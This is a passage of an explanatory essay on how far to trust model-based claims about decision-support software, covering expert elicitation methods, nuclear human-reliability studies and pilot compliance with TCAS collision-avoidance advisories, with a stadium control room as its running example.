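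Philosophers call this way of judging models *adequacy for purpose* or fitness for purpose. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2024) lists it as one conception of model quality, alongside accurate and comprehensive representation and relevant similarity. An evaluator judging adequacy for purpose has to consider who will use the model, how, and under what conditions, as well as compare the model with the thing it represents. For example, a detailed crowd simulation that takes an hour to run may be excellent for redesigning a concourse but too slow for an operator who has six minutes to close a gate.

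Climate scientists have made this kind of judgement about CMIP6, a coordinated set of global climate models. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how they gave some of the models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

Parker lists scarce observations and the difficulty of assessing a model's parts separately among the obstacles to evaluating models. The second matters in the control room because errors in two parts can cancel. A modeller who assumes a catch rate of 0.70 and a response rate of 0.60 gets 88.4% timely detection, and the result is the same if the true rates are 0.525 and 0.80. The model is then adequate for predicting detection with the present staff and software, but not for deciding whether to train the operator, because it predicts that perfect responses would raise detection to 94% when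 the true figure would be 90.5%.

### Explaining what happened, or what could have happened

Philosophers disagree about whether very simple models, often called toy models, explain actual events. Their usual example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Two kinds of resident live on a grid and move if fewer than, say, 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind. Although these preferences are mild, the grid usually ends up sharply divided. This refutes the idea that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it does not show what divided any particular city.

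Some philosophers conclude that the model explains only how segregation could arise, because income, housing policy and discrimination also matter and no established theory shows how mild preferences combine with them. Others reply that the model correctly identifies a tendency in real cities, and that this tendency can explain segregation even when other causes are at work. Still others accept that the tendency may be real but point out that it may not have caused segregation in a given city.

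The third view is the most useful for an accident investigation. Suppose an operator misses a build-up at Gate C a month after the software arrives. The operator may have become less watchful, but if a roof strut hid the crowd from the camera, a watchful operator would have missed it too. The model cannot distinguish between these causes. Recordings of what the operator was looking at might help to do so. Without such evidence, the investigators should write only that vigilance loss could have caused the miss.

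### Five grades of claim

These distinctions give a scale of claims about decision support, from easiest to hardest to justify. The table restates "The software improves detection" at each level. The numbers in the last two versions are invented.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is possible | One correct run or derivation in which it occurs, with causes that could exist in a control room | "Alerts can help an operator deal with more hazards in time." |
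| A conclusion follows from stated assumptions | Verification and a full list of the assumptions | "If the operator alone notices 80% of hazards, acts on every alert and stays as watchful as before, software that catches 70% of the missed hazards raises timely detection to 94%." |
| A ranking holds over a stated range | The same ranking throughout the range and, for a real decision, evidence that the range covers the real values | "For an operator who notices 80% of hazards alone, the software helps if it catches at least 35% of missed hazards, the operator acts on at least half of those alerts, and own detection falls by no more than four points." |
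| An effect has a stated size | Measurements from operators who use the software, with their statistical uncertainty | "In eight control rooms, the software raised timely detection by 4 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 7)." |
| A named venue will see that effect | Evidence of the size, plus measurements at the venue or good reasons to think it resembles the places studied | "At this stadium, the software will raise timely detection by about 4 points next season." |

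The claim about the ranking is easy to check because the result always improves as $c$ or $r$ rises and worsens as $d$ rises. The modeller therefore needs to test only the lowest $c$ and $r$ with the highest $d$, which gives 80.2%, just above the 80% for the operator alone. In a more complicated model, the worst result may lie inside the ranges instead of at their ends, so the modeller has to search for it.

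Estimating the size of an effect is much harder than ranking options. The benchmark *RehearsalBench* (2026) had AI models forecast how changes such as AI assistance for staff would affect simulated banks. On average across runs, every model predicted the right direction for every effect. But the models predicted that AI assistance would cut handling time by 9.0 to 12.6 seconds, overstating the simulator's figure of 8.6 seconds by 5% to 47%. One possible reason, still untested, is that all the models had access to vendor materials that exaggerated the benefits. A stadium modeller who takes the catch rate from a supplier's brochure could overstate the benefit in the same way.

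Another example is the model of alerts and limited staff time in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026). It has 100 people whose need for a service is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An algorithm ranks them perfectly by need and flags those at the top. Flagged people request the service with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.1. If there are more requests than places, requesters are chosen at random. Flagging the top 40% produces 30 requests on average. With 40 places, flagging the top 60% is better, so that no place stays empty. With only 10 places, flagging the top 30% is better, because fewer low-need requests then compete for them.

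The 40% rule is therefore second best in both cases, as Chan and colleagues point out, but the size of the loss is very different. With 40 places, switching to the better rule raises the total need served from 21 to 26, or 24%. With 10 places, the total rises from 7.0 to 7.1, or about 1%, so there is much reason to change the rule only when there are 40 places.

Chan and colleagues calibrated a simulation to data from a sepsis warning system in eight New York hospitals to estimate the size of the effect in a real service. They report that, in the simulation, commonly used alert thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best threshold achieved. This is better evidence of the effect's size than a simulation with invented inputs could provide. But 40% is the worst case they simulated, and only a trial could show how much the hospitals would gain from changing their thresholds.

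### How two recent papers word their results

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes judging an AI system by simulating its decisions across many possible futures and checking how often the outcomes are unacceptable. He writes that all results are conditional on the simulated scenarios and other stated choices, and that they support no unconditional claims about real-world frequencies. He also distinguishes discovering that a failure can happen from estimating how likely it is, which corresponds to the difference between claiming that a mechanism is possible and claiming that an effect has a stated size.

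A wrong assumption can push a simulation's result in either direction. As in the comparison between the software and the stewards, a figure is a bound only if someone has shown which way the errors go. Duffey calls the results of a poorly calibrated simulation "bounds under stated assumptions", which is cautious but still too strong.

Duffey's example shows how much the results depend on the assumptions. A simulated system runs for 20 steps, with a 2% chance at each step of entering a bad state that it cannot leave. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 points per normal step and a conservative one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 points for each step in the bad state, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 on entering it. In 200,000 simulated runs of each, the aggressive policy averaged 8.8 points and the conservative one 8.9, but the aggressive policy scored −40 or lower, the range counted as unacceptable,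 in 7.8% of runs, compared with 2.0% for the conservative one.

That gap comes entirely from the 10-point penalty. Without it, either policy would reach −40 only by entering the bad state at the first step, which has a 2% chance, and the aggressive policy would have the better average, at about 12.1. Duffey writes in his introduction that systems with equal predictive performance "can exhibit" very different extreme outcomes, and one constructed example is enough to support that. Later he writes that the experiment "demonstrates" that the important differences emerge "only" in the distribution of outcomes, but one example cannot show that they never emerge elsewhere.

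*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a system-dynamics model of a human planner and an AI that spend an hour assessing whether a cyberattack on an air-defence network would cause disproportionate harm to civilians. The operation is hypothetical, and the paper gives no data source for the starting values, such as 0.50 for human expertise and 0.40 for trust. In the simulation, trust collapses faster than the oversight rules can reduce the AI's authority, and the attack passes the proportionality test for only 44% of the hour.

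From this, Maathuis and Cools conclude that "the results show the effectivity and usefulness of the model". One of their reasons is that it reproduces behaviour expected from military doctrine, such as reducing the AI's autonomy when uncertainty is high. But their equation for the AI's authority subtracts a term for uncertainty, so they built that behaviour into the model. Finding it in the output verifies that the model works as designed, but is not evidence about real planners. They leave validation across different military settings to future research.

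The simulation supports more modest claims. For example, it shows that trust can collapse faster than oversight rules reduce an AI's authority, and that the attack passes the test for 44% of the hour with these equations and starting values. Calling the model effective would require evidence that it predicts how real planning teams behave, or that teams who use it make better decisions.

### Does this much caution make models useless?

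An analyst might object that stadium managers have to decide something, and that a rough number is better than none. One of Hodges's colleagues told him much the same, adding that the hard part is knowing when it is true. Hodges agreed, but asked whether there was a cheaper or more honest way to reach the rough answer.

Many decisions can be made without estimating the size of the benefit. The stadium can choose the stewards by an *a fortiori* argument. It also has good reason to measure vigilance before paying for a better algorithm, because the break-even formula shows that a small loss of vigilance can cancel the benefit. A plausible mechanism is reason enough to accept a free trial that does not distract the operator.

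The objection is stronger when the decision depends on price. Suppose the software costs £100,000 a year and the stadium has 30 hazards a year. An improvement of 14 percentage points would mean about four more hazards dealt with in time, at roughly £24,000 each. An improvement of 4.2 points would mean just over one, at about £79,000. A stadium might reasonably pay the first price and refuse the second, so knowing that the software helps is not enough to make the decision. In *RehearsalBench*, the AI models forecast the direction of every effect correctly, yet none explicitly recommended leaving things as they were, even at the two banks where no available plan reliably beat doing nothing. When the size of an effect matters and nobody has measured it, a rough estimate may still be the best available basis for a decision, but the stadium should treat the purchase as a gamble and prefer a contract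 it can cancel.

The opposite objection is that this careful wording is wasted because readers skip the caveats and remember the percentage. Hodges took the danger seriously and called the temptation to use a bad model's numbers "unbearable". A manager at RAND told him that some decisions, such as setting the ratio of American to Soviet arms reductions, require a specific number, and that people might accept the number only if it came from a model. The manager saw no harm in presenting it as a model's result if the analysts had privately satisfied themselves that the number was good. Hodges thought this hid the real basis for the number.

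Radpour warns that readers may take a benchmark's 70% pass mark as an absolute measure of danger. But his own table gives a "net safety gain" of 14 percentage points, while the caveat that people must act on the AI's prompts appears only in the text, so a reader who copies the table will lose it. Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Unlike the 14-point gain, this effect was measured, but it was measured in people diagnosing patients, and applying it to laboratory hazards would need a separate argument.

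Writers can make it harder for readers to remember a number without its conditions. A percentage is unnecessary when the claim is only that a mechanism is possible. When a percentage depends on assumptions, the most important ones belong in the same sentence, and in the same row of any table. Putting an unfavourable result next to the favourable one also helps. For the control room, a summary could report the 94% and the 79.5% together, each with its assumptions.

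## How accurate are expert estimates of human performance and rare events?

The assumptions behind figures such as the 94% and the 79.5% usually come from experts, and a study may state only that practitioners confirmed its values. That can mean that the modeller showed someone a table containing 80% and they did not object. A supervisor who would have said 65% without a prompt may accept 80% after seeing it in the table, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Agreement also doesn't show how uncertain the supervisor is, because someone who is sure of the figure to within two points and someone who has no idea can both agree to it.

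With structured elicitation, the analyst tries to avoid both problems by asking experts for a range before they see any number.

### From choosing experts to a final distribution

One widely used protocol is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. To estimate the own-detection rate, the analyst begins with a question that a measurement could answer in principle: "Reviewers find 100 hazards in recordings of evening matches at this stadium, with one operator on duty and no software. How many did the operator notice in time to act?" In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) recommend describing such a thought experiment to make the question clear. Supervisors asked "How good are your operators?" could give different answers even if they agreed about all the facts.

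Next, the analyst recruits the experts. In the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed, panels had between 4 and 48 members. Six supervisors from different stadiums would be better than six from one control room, because those from one room have all watched the same matches. The software's supplier can explain what the software does, but has an interest in the answer.

The analyst also prepares *seed questions*, which the experts can't already answer but the analyst can, or soon will. One might be "Of 400 radio calls that another stadium logged last season, how many did a steward answer within 30 seconds?" The studies in the review used 7 to 21 seed questions, most often 10.

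Each expert then answers both the seed questions and the real questions with three numbers, which are the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 5% chance of exceeding the third. A supervisor might answer 70, 80 and 90 hazards out of 100, which makes 70 to 90 the 90% interval. Experts can answer in individual interviews or at a supervised meeting where they talk first and then answer separately. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to a large mailing list.

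Finally, the analyst combines the answers by averaging the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their intervals is simpler but can produce a range that none of them considers likely. If one supervisor is 90% sure that the rate is between 50% and 60%, and another is 90% sure that it is between 85% and 95%, the averaged interval runs from 67.5% to 77.5%. Averaging the distributions preserves the disagreement. The analyst can then remove one expert at a time to see how much the result depends on each.

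Two other common protocols rely more on discussion. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts write down private judgements and then discuss them with a facilitator. They then agree on one distribution that an impartial observer could reasonably hold after listening to them. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also starts with private estimates and a discussion, but each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates.

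Discussion lets a supervisor who knows that a roof strut blocks a camera change everyone else's mind, but it also gives influence to a senior police commander whom nobody wants to contradict. IDEA's private second round reduces the pressure to defer. Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer seed questions. This requires finding good seed questions, which Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call "fairly demanding".

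### How Cooke's method scores an expert

The three percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The *calibration score* measures how well the seed answers fit this pattern. (It is unrelated to model calibration.) Suppose there are $N$ seed questions and the truth falls in interval $k$ for a share $s_k$ of them. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the review by Cooke and colleagues, defines the score as

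$$A = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right), \qquad p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05).$$

The sum is zero when the shares match the expected pattern and grows as they depart from it. $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large the quantity on the right would be by chance. So $A$ is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the pattern at least this badly, and it equals 1 when the fit is perfect.

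Suppose a supervisor gives 90% intervals for 20 seed questions and only 10 contain the truth. A well-calibrated expert would expect 18. If each interval independently has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the chance of 10 or fewer successes is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{10}\binom{20}{j}\,0.9^{\,j}\,0.1^{\,20-j} \approx 0.000007,$$

or about 7 in a million. Bad luck is not a credible explanation, and the supervisor's intervals are almost certainly too narrow. By contrast, a well-calibrated expert has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer, so four misses would be no cause for concern.

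The supervisor's calibration score differs because it also depends on where the misses fall and uses a large-sample approximation. If five true values fall in each of the four intervals, the score is 0.00014. If all ten misses are above the 95th percentile, it drops to 0.0000002, because the supervisor has consistently guessed too low as well as being overconfident.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so Cooke's method also has an *information score*. For one question, in the simplest version, it is

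$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{b_k},$$

where $b_k$ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that interval $k$ takes up. The analyst averages this over the questions. If the range is 0 to 100 hazards, the answer "70, 80, 90" scores 1.19 and the vaguer "55, 75, 95" scores 0.61. Halving the width of the 90% interval roughly doubles the score. The truth does not enter into it, so an expert can be highly informative and wrong.

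The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w = A \cdot I \ \text{ if } A \ge \alpha, \qquad w = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the overconfident supervisor, whose calibration score is 0.00014, has an average information score of 1.19. A colleague's average information score is only 0.61, but 16 of the colleague's 20 intervals contain the true value, with two misses on each side, which gives a calibration score of 0.62. Even without a cut-off, the colleague gets more than 2,000 times as much weight. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does, and information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

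The analyst usually chooses the cut-off $\alpha$ that gives the combined distribution the highest score on the seed questions. This is called optimising the weights, and it often excludes experts with respectable scores. The cut-off also makes the scoring rule "proper", meaning that experts maximise their long-run expected score by stating what they believe. Nane and Cooke, in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, distinguish rewarding honesty from rewarding quality, and a rule that makes experts honest may still be poor at identifying the best ones.

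### How well do experts do on questions with known answers?

In the 49 studies, all done after 2006, 530 experts estimated 580 quantities from their own fields. Only 140 of the experts (26%) had a calibration score of at least 0.05, the conventional pass mark in statistics, though most studies had one or two who passed. The standard is lenient. With ten seed questions, an expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only six times can still pass if the misses fall evenly on both sides. But an expert whose medians are all too high fails even if every interval contains the truth.

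Two of the 49 studies were about operator error, one among air traffic controllers and one among flight crews, and each used five experts. The others covered subjects such as volcanoes, infectious disease and invasive fish, so they are better evidence about experts in general than about control-room supervisors.

Asking experts for their uncertainty improved even their combined best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200, because averaging distributions gives less influence to a few very high guesses. Across the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights.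 Performance weights therefore reduced the error by 39% (1 − 1/1.65), not the 65% that Cooke and colleagues report. Even 39% probably overstates the benefit of performance weights, because the same seed questions seem to have been used both to set the weights and to test them.

A fairer, out-of-sample test leaves out some seed questions when setting the weights. With ten questions, the analyst sets the weights on eight, tests the combination on the other two, and repeats this for all 45 possible splits. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 2 in 10 million.

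The combined score is again calibration times information, and performance weights scored higher entirely because of information. Their calibration scores averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.50. Their distributions were narrower but slightly less well calibrated. For the stadium, a narrower range for the vigilance loss could settle whether the loss is below the break-even point, but only if the range contains the true value.

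Two test questions are also too few to judge a distribution well. The weights can be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one split, and seven of those eight had weights ranging from zero to 100%, depending on which 13 questions were used to set them. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests can validate the weighting method but not the particular combination a study uses.

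They therefore tried shuffling the experts' answers within each panel, which should make no difference if experts differ only by luck. For each study, they randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the experts, a thousand times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others. It does not show that ten questions are enough to identify them, or that someone who is good at estimating radio response times is also good at estimating vigilance loss.

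Cooke devised the method, so comparisons by others are useful. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a rival way of combining estimates on 45 older studies, with a score that rewards putting high probability on the true answer. The probability that the rival had a better average score was 0.999 when compared with equal weights, but only 0.66 when compared with Cooke's weights. Cooke's weights therefore performed fairly well, but an analyst may do as well without them.

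*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures of calibration on 6,864 expert estimates from 49 studies and found that the measures behave differently, so an expert's weight may depend on which measure the analyst picks.

The newest criticism, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), is about seed questions whose answers are related. Suppose the stadium's 20 questions form ten pairs, each pair about one match, and the two intervals in a pair either both contain the true answer or both miss it. The chance that a well-calibrated expert captures only 10 of the 20 answers then rises from 7 in a million to about 1.6 in 1,000. In simulated panels of eight experts with related questions, optimised weights gave almost all the weight to one or two experts and did little or no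 better than equal weights on new questions. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error score by 13% to 19%. An analyst with few or related seed questions has good reason to skip the optimisation and to report the equal-weight result as well.

### Predictions tested on nuclear crews

Nuclear engineers have tested predictions of human performance more directly. In *human reliability analysis* (HRA), analysts estimate the chance that a crew will fail at a particular task during an accident. They combine interviews, procedures and their own judgement with a published method such as THERP, whose dependence levels appeared earlier. Two large studies compared analysts' predictions with what real crews did in simulators.

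*The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2014, covered 14 licensed crews at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the chance of failure for a set of actions in four accident scenarios. The staff who analysed the crews' performance did not see the predictions, and the assessors summarised them before learning how the crews had done.

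Even after the assessors set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each action, the analysts' remaining estimates differed by a factor of up to about 100 in the scenarios with a ruptured steam-generator tube and up to about 10 in those with a loss of cooling water. No method consistently gave the most cautious estimates, so a regulator could not pick one and treat its results as upper limits.

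Many analysts were also too optimistic about the hardest actions. One action required crews to notice within five minutes that a valve they had just closed was leaking. All seven crews who faced it failed, but one team of analysts had estimated the chance of failure at 2.5%. If that estimate were right and the crews' results were independent, the chance of all seven failing would be about 6 in a trillion. NRC attributes the optimism partly to analysts who assumed that a crew would understand the situation once it had the right procedure open. Others recognised the difficulties but did not raise their estimates of failure to match.

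The crews' failure rate depended heavily on conditions. When the tube ruptured and the instruments worked, one of 14 crews took too long to find and isolate the damaged steam generator. When another fault also hid the usual radiation signals, seven of the 14 did. An expert who gives a single failure rate for "isolating the steam generator" is averaging over very different situations. The stadium's 0.80 is also an average, which in the roof-strut example combines 97.5% for hazards in plain view with 10% for those behind the strut.

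Analysts were sometimes too pessimistic. In the scenario with a loss of cooling water and misleading gauges, seven of ten crews started emergency cooling too late to stop the steam generators from boiling dry. Many analysts gave such crews a high chance of also missing the later deadline for preventing reactor core damage, mainly because they applied dependence rules like THERP's. All seven crews met the later deadline because it had become easier over time to see that the gauges were wrong.

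Some of the analysts objected that they had not been able to visit the plant or interview its staff. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) therefore let nine teams visit an American plant, watch a crew train and question the instructors. The teams used four methods or combinations of methods, with at least two teams using each. Four crews then worked through the scenarios, although one crew could not finish all of them.

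Agreement improved somewhat. The estimates differed by a factor of 10 to 30 for most actions, but by about 1,000 for the easiest one. Teams using the same method usually came within a factor of ten of each other, though sometimes for quite different reasons. For one action, two teams used the same curve to convert the time available for diagnosis into a chance of failure. One team estimated 23 minutes and got 1.3%, while the other estimated 36 minutes and got 0.05%, a 27-fold difference.

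The estimates mostly rose with the difficulty of the action, so they were more useful for ranking problems than for quantifying them. But most methods again underestimated the hardest action, which all four crews failed. An instructor had told one team that the action would be easy and that crews would finish in time, and an instructor also convinced a second team that it was easy. A third team asked instructors to talk through the procedure step by step, and concluded that crews would have more trouble. In the simulator, the crews started the procedure late and ran out of time.

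Neither study measured real accidents, and both included deliberately difficult scenarios. The small number of crews also limits what can be learned about rare failures. When none of 14 crews fails, the true chance of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 13%, so a wide range of predictions fits the result. The evidence that predictions were too optimistic is much stronger, because it comes from actions that most or all crews failed.

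### What practitioners know and what they rarely see

The instructors knew the procedures well but misjudged how long they would take in an unfamiliar emergency. Forester and colleagues still found that interviews usually helped analysts understand how a scenario would unfold. A stadium supervisor can say which gates get crowded, who has to approve a closure and which cameras the staff distrust. Supervisors have seen these things many times and would soon find out if they were wrong, so their knowledge is good evidence for the model's structure and for the kinds of failure it should include.

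Even a long career may include too few rare events for an expert to estimate their frequency well. Suppose a serious crush develops at one in every 1,000 stadium events. A supervisor who has worked 30 events a year for 20 years has seen 600, and has a 55% chance of never having seen a crush. That supervisor might say crushes never happen, while an equally experienced colleague who has seen one might say they happen once in 600 events. Five supervisors who worked at the same stadium throughout have seen the same 600 events, so their agreement adds little evidence.

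The four rates in the control-room formula also differ in how much a supervisor can know about them:

- Supervisors' memories have the same gap as the control-room log, so their estimates of the own-detection rate are likely to be too high unless they have reviewed recordings.
- For the catch rate, they would have to know how the software performs on hazards that nobody in the control room noticed. Running the software on reviewed recordings would be better than asking them.
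- They have some relevant experience of the response rate, from fire alarms and turnstile faults, though the new alerts may be less reliable or arrive at busier times.
- Nobody at a stadium without the software has experienced the vigilance loss. Operators asked to predict it must estimate how a tool they have never used would change their attention over months, probably without their noticing.

Seed questions can help test experts' estimates of the own-detection rate if another venue has reviewed its recordings, and of the response rate if records of existing alarms are available. For the vigilance loss, the closest seed questions would come from workplaces that already use similar software. If an expert answered questions about queues and radio calls well, that would give little reason to trust their estimate of the vigilance loss.

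### Can a good expert beat unrepresentative data?

Measurements from the wrong setting can be more misleading than an experienced supervisor's estimate. Suppose volunteers in a simulator, with nothing else to do, act correctly on 90% of 200 alerts. The 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 94%, but the rate at the real stadium is 60%. Testing more volunteers would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A supervisor who knows how busy the radio gets before kick-off and estimates 45% to 75% is closer to the truth.

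The nuclear studies give this reply some support, because expert judgement helped most when it was based on observations. NRC's assessors relied more on a ranking of the actions by difficulty than on failure counts, because the counts could not distinguish between actions that no crew had failed. Experts made that ranking using their own judgement, after studying recordings, logs and interviews from the simulator sessions. The instructors who predicted that a task would be easy had no such evidence.

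Anyone who dislikes the data can also give this reply, so the expert's advantage needs checking. An analyst could give supervisors the response rate measured at one stadium and ask them to predict the rate measured at another. If their predictions are reliably closer to the second rate than the unadjusted first rate is, the supervisors have shown that they can correct for differences between venues. If no second measurement exists, the study can still report the original figure alongside the supervisor's adjustment and the reason for it, so that readers who disagree with the adjustment still have the data.

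### What to report about each estimate

A reader needs five pieces of information about every parameter that experts set. The table gives an invented entry for the own-detection rate.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who answered | Six control-room supervisors from five stadiums, with 4 to 22 years' experience. One had advised the software's supplier. |
| The exact question | "Reviewers find 100 hazards in recordings of evening matches at this stadium, with one operator on duty and no software. How many did the operator notice in time to act?" |
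| The range | Combined 5th percentile 52%, median 78%, 95th percentile 93% |
| The disagreement | Individual medians ran from 60% to 90%. The two lowest came from supervisors who had reviewed recordings. |
| How the analyst combined the answers | Average of the six distributions with equal weights. Performance weights from ten seed questions gave a median of 70%. |

The entry on disagreement may be the most useful, because it suggests that the supervisors with the best information think operators miss more than the other supervisors think they do. A single value of 0.78 would hide this difference. The range matters because the modeller has to carry it through to the final result. If a language model stood in for any of the experts, the first entry should record that too.

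None of this requires a large budget. A modeller who made one phone call can write, "One supervisor suggested about 80%. We did not ask for a range."

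## Do operators respond to machine advice as the models assume?

The response rate and the vigilance loss are hard to judge from experience, because both describe how people behave once they have the software. Aviation has an unusually long record of that behaviour. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry, tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb, descend or level off when it predicts a dangerously close pass. TCAS follows fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense, but it leaves the decision to the pilot, and radar records what the aircraft does next.

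### An imaginary pilot with a five-second delay

According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), TCAS software chooses its instruction to the pilot, called a *resolution advisory*, in two steps. It first projects the aircraft's path for a climb and for a descent, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft. It then picks the strength of the manoeuvre, which may only limit a climb or may require a descent at a set speed. Both steps assume that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates steadily.

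The assumed acceleration is 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, which changes vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. A pilot in level flight who is told to descend at 1,500 feet per minute would reach that speed after 5 + 3.1 = 8.1 seconds. A pilot who was climbing at 1,500 feet per minute would need 5 + 6.2 = 11.2 seconds.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) uses the same numbers in its standard pilot model, which analysts use to simulate how safe TCAS makes flying. Analysts therefore often test TCAS under the same assumptions about pilots that its designers made, which is the kind of easy test Hodges objected to.

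### What radar recorded

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, compared the pilot assumed in simulations with real pilots. They used American radar recordings from 2008 to 2016, mostly from the airspace around large airports, and kept 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. Pilots complied 56% of the time, where complying meant that the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. This threshold was lenient, since the advisories asked for 1,500 feet per minute, but the recordings were too coarse to measure delay or acceleration.

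Even that figure includes some pilots who may not have responded. An aircraft already descending at 500 feet per minute when the pilot is told to descend passes the 400-foot test if it keeps descending at that rate. This probably explains why estimated compliance was above 99.9% in some of these encounters.

Five features of an encounter predicted whether the pilot would comply. The strongest two were whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical direction and whether both aircraft were approaching parallel runways. Pilots complied with 29% of advisories that reversed their direction and about 71% of the others. On parallel approaches, they complied with only 7% of the reversals. The other three were the horizontal distance between the aircraft, the aircraft's vertical speed, and whether the advisory was to climb or descend. In an earlier American study that Londner and Moss cite,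 compliance also differed between climb advisories (41%) and descend advisories (59%).

European results depend heavily on the scoring method. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, analysed 1,176 advisories from a year of radar data, each lasting at least eight seconds. Under a strict method, which checked the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory, pilots correctly followed 38% of advisories and flew in the opposite direction in 34%. Under a second method, which allowed for the five-second delay, the 0.25 g acceleration and the aircraft's initial vertical speed, they followed 55% and flew in the opposite direction in 1%.

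Most of the apparent opposite responses were just slow. If an aircraft is climbing at over 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues an instruction to level off, and it is still climbing eight seconds later, the strict method classifies the response as opposite, even if the pilot has begun to slow the climb. The method can therefore classify a response as opposite even when the pilot behaves exactly as the standard model assumes.

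Even under the more generous method, compliance with the most demanding advisories was low. At eight seconds, pilots were correctly following 30% of climb advisories and 34% of descend advisories, compared with 62% to 69% of level-off advisories. The climb and descend shares were no higher at twelve seconds. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary last updated in March 2025, still relies on this dataset and calls for separate research into why pilots do not comply.

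Pilots' own accounts are much more favourable. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, pilots reported not following 15% of advisories. By contrast, *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study of the Boston area in which only 13% of responses met the design assumptions for both speed and promptness. Another 64% were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and 23% were in the wrong direction.

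| Source of the estimate | What counted as following the advisory | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston study | The assumed promptness and vertical speed | 13% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, strict method | The required vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, second method | Enough progress towards that speed after 8 seconds | 55% |
| Londner and Moss | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |
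| Pilot survey | The pilot's own account | about 85% |

The definition explains a lot of the differences between the studies, since a single set of European recordings produced both 38% and 55% depending on the definition used. It does not explain all of them, because the studies also covered different airspace, years and types of advisory. A stadium measuring its response rate would face the same choice. It could count an operator as having acted on an alert if they radio a steward within a minute, or only if the steward closes the gate before crowding becomes dangerous.

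Judging by the survey, a modeller who used expert elicitation, asking experienced pilots how often they follow TCAS, would get a figure about 30 percentage points above the radar estimates that define compliance more generously. This may be because pilots sincerely regard a gentle climb as following an instruction to climb.

### Why ignoring an alert can be safe

American pilots may disregard an advisory if they believe following it would endanger the flight, or if they can clearly see the other aircraft and stay away from it. They often have good reason to. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. Another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly side by side.

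On a parallel approach, a pilot who obeys an instruction to climb has to abandon the landing. If the other aircraft is in plain view and staying on its own path, climbing disrupts traffic for little benefit. Londner and Moss found that 92% of the advisories pilots ignored on these approaches were instructions to climb.

Visual contact was the main reason for not following an advisory in the survey, but it accounted for only 45% of cases. Michalski and Drozdowski found that pilots often failed to follow advisories even at high altitude, where aircraft approach faster and pilots are less likely to see each other. Under the strict method, only 14% of climb responses above 29,000 feet counted as correct.

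The 56% is therefore a poor direct estimate of the response rate $r$, which covers only alerts about real hazards that the operator has missed. Most of the radar encounters were relatively safe, and pilots had often spotted the other aircraft themselves. Pilots might respond better in real danger, or worse if years of unnecessary advisories have taught them to expect false alarms.

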